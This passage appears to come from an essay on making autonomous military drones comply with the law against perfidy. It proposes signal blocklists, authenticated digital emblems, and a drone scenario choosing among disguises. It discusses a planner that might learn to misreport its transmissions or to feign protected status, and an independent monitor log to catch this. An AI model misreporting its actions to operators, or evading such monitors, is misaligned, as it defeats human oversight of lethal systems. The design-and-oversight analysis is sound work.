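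The governor also examines only lethal actions. If a robot transmitted a medical code and fired ten minutes later, the governor would check the shot but not the code. Arkin and colleagues cover deception in the same paper, but as a separate line of research.

### Extending the governor to signals

An engineer could put a similar check in front of the transmitter, the display panels and anything else that can send a false signal. One of its rules might look like this:

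| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Additional Protocol I, Article 38 |
| Description | Do not imitate a medical transport |
| Active | Always |
| Condition | The signal matches a protected medical code AND the vehicle has no medical authorisation |

The fourth step would need to change because the governor fires only when its orders require force, and few orders would require a particular ruse. The signal check should instead test whether the signal is permitted, using a list of deceptions the commander approved for the mission. If a signal is neither forbidden nor on that list, the system should refer the decision to a person.

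An autonomous system should have a fixed list of prohibited signals that no commander can edit, including the red cross, red crescent and red crystal, medical transponder codes, flags of truce, offers of surrender, distress calls, and the signs of the United Nations and neutral states. The transmitter should block these signals, because blocking them is more reliable than penalising misuse, which the system might learn on its own. A drone that carries wounded soldiers needs the medical code, so the army would have to authorise such vehicles separately and keep them unarmed.

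The third part is a record for the operator, which should come from a component that monitors what the transmitter sends. The planner has a record only of the transmissions it planned, and it might have learned to report them misleadingly. Each entry would give the time, the false identity in plain words, what the enemy was supposed to believe, and who authorised the deception. With confession training, the planner could add its own account for the operator to compare with the monitor's. Each entry can also include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that altering an old entry would visibly break the chain of codes after it.

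### How an authenticated emblem would work

The signal list stops a law-abiding army's machines from sending false claims of protection. The digital emblem that the ICRC is developing would, if authenticated, help everyone else detect them.

Authentication of this kind normally uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. A hospital keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign a statement such as "the server at this address belongs to a hospital and is protected until 31 December". Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the hospital signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since. A *certificate* is a second signed statement, from an authority such as a health ministry, that the public key belongs to that hospital.

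A military server that copies a hospital's digital emblem fails the check because the copied emblem names the hospital's address. If the military instead signs a new statement with its own key, the check fails because no trusted authority has certified that key for medical use.

Enemies may not trust each other's health ministries, so an emblem would be more convincing with certificates from several authorities, perhaps including a neutral one. Attackers must also be able to check an emblem without being detected. If checking it alerted the defenders, attackers would skip the check, and the emblem would not protect the hospital displaying it.

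A valid digital signature shows only that an authority vouched for the server. Someone may since have moved a command post into the hospital or stolen its signing key. An attacker also cannot treat a hospital as a lawful target just because it has no signature, since the law protects hospitals whether or not they display an emblem. Classifiers would still be needed for vehicles and buildings without a valid signature, and an enemy could still try to fool those classifiers.

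### A drone with a choice of disguises

Suppose two states that have joined the Protocol are at war. One sends an armed drone to attack a crewed radar station. The drone's planner compares three disguises and estimates the chance of reaching the station with each: 60 per cent if the drone looks like a bomber on radar, which would draw missiles towards empty sky behind it; 75 per cent if it carries an enemy marking; and 90 per cent if it uses a medical code. These numbers are invented.

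The planner proposes the medical code first because it is the most likely to work. The signal check finds the code on the fixed list, so the transmitter does not send it. Sending it would be misuse of a protected signal even if the attack failed, and possibly perfidy if the attack killed the crew.

Whether the drone may use the enemy marking depends on the marking's form. Article 39 prohibits the use of enemy insignia during an attack, so the check blocks a painted or illuminated emblem. It is not settled whether an electronic code that identifies the drone to the enemy's air defences as friendly counts as an enemy emblem, so the drone refers that decision to its operator, who can consult a lawyer. If the radio link fails or nobody answers in time, the drone does not use the code.

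A drone can make itself look like a bomber by returning a stronger radar echo. A bomber is a lawful target, so this disguise is a lawful ruse. The same equipment might let the drone imitate an airliner, a disguise that a commander would have no reason to approve.

| Disguise | What the system does | What the operator is told |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber's radar signature | Allows it within the approved area | The drone is imitating a bomber; the start and end times |
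| Airliner's radar signature | Blocks it, because the drone would be feigning civilian status before an attack | The planner proposed posing as an airliner; nothing was sent |
| Painted or illuminated enemy emblem | Blocks it under Article 39 | The planner proposed an enemy emblem; nothing was displayed |
| Enemy electronic identification code | Asks a person, and does not send it without an answer | What the code would make the enemy believe, and why its legality is uncertain |
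| Medical code | Blocks it at the transmitter | The planner proposed posing as a medical aircraft; nothing was sent |

The operator also needs to know about the blocked proposals. A single request for a medical code may be a quirk of the planner. If the planner requests one on every mission, training has probably reinforced feigning protected status, and the planner may start to propose imitations that the list doesn't cover.

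A radio report could reveal the drone's position or expose the ruse. The operator can avoid most of that risk by approving the bomber disguise before launch. The drone then only needs to send short encrypted messages when it departs from the plan, and the operator can retrieve the full record after the drone returns.

### Where the design could fail

The bomber disguise shows how much legality depends on context. Near an air route, a false bomber could lead a missile crew to fire at a passing airliner. The commander would have to limit the disguise to areas and times where that risk is low, and the drone would have to stop imitating a bomber if an airliner strayed into the area. Feigned damage is another example. The law does not protect broken machines, but some would still call it perfidy if a weapon pretended to be broken and then killed the soldiers who came to inspect it. A cautious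 designer would therefore have the system refer the decision to a person.

The rules also differ between states. The United States has not accepted the Protocol's broad ban on enemy uniforms, so an American system might permit a disguise that a German one blocks. Each army would need to load the right rules for each conflict. Anyone who can change the rules could also disable one, so changes should need two people's approval and appear in the record.

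A list of forbidden signals works well for emblems, which have a known form, but nobody can list every way of looking like a civilian. A small quadcopter resembles a hobbyist's drone even without a disguise. A designer could run each proposed signal past several classifiers built to resemble the enemy's, and refer it to a person if any of them classified it as civilian. This would catch some stickers and noise patterns that mean nothing to human eyes, but miss others because the enemy's real classifier may behave differently. The test is also legally useful, because an army that has seen the result can no longer claim not to know why a pattern works.

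Commanders have good reasons to keep a deception secret from most of their own side. A captured soldier cannot reveal a ruse he never heard about. But the person who authorises a false signal has to know what it is, and so does anyone who can stop it. Neighbouring units need to know less, perhaps only that they should ignore bomber echoes in a certain valley for the next hour. Even that warning reveals something, so a commander might decide not to give it and risk confusing her own air defences. The system should leave that decision to her and never withhold the information from her to protect the secret.

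The record is the part most likely to fail through neglect. A monitor wired to the transmitter records what the drone sent, but not what its painted panels looked like from the ground or whether a broken reflector made the bomber look like something else. Another aircraft could observe the drone on some missions to check the record. An operator with twenty drones will also stop reading if each one sends her hundreds of entries. The system should interrupt her only for a blocked protected signal, a doubtful case or a mismatch between what the planner and the monitor report, and it should require her answer before the drone uses a doubtful disguise.

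None of the official texts expressly requires such a record of false signals, but a weapons reviewer could make one a condition of approval. The reviewer could also check whether operators read the entries during trials. If they did not, the reviewer would have reason to send the interface back for changes, even if every entry was accurate.
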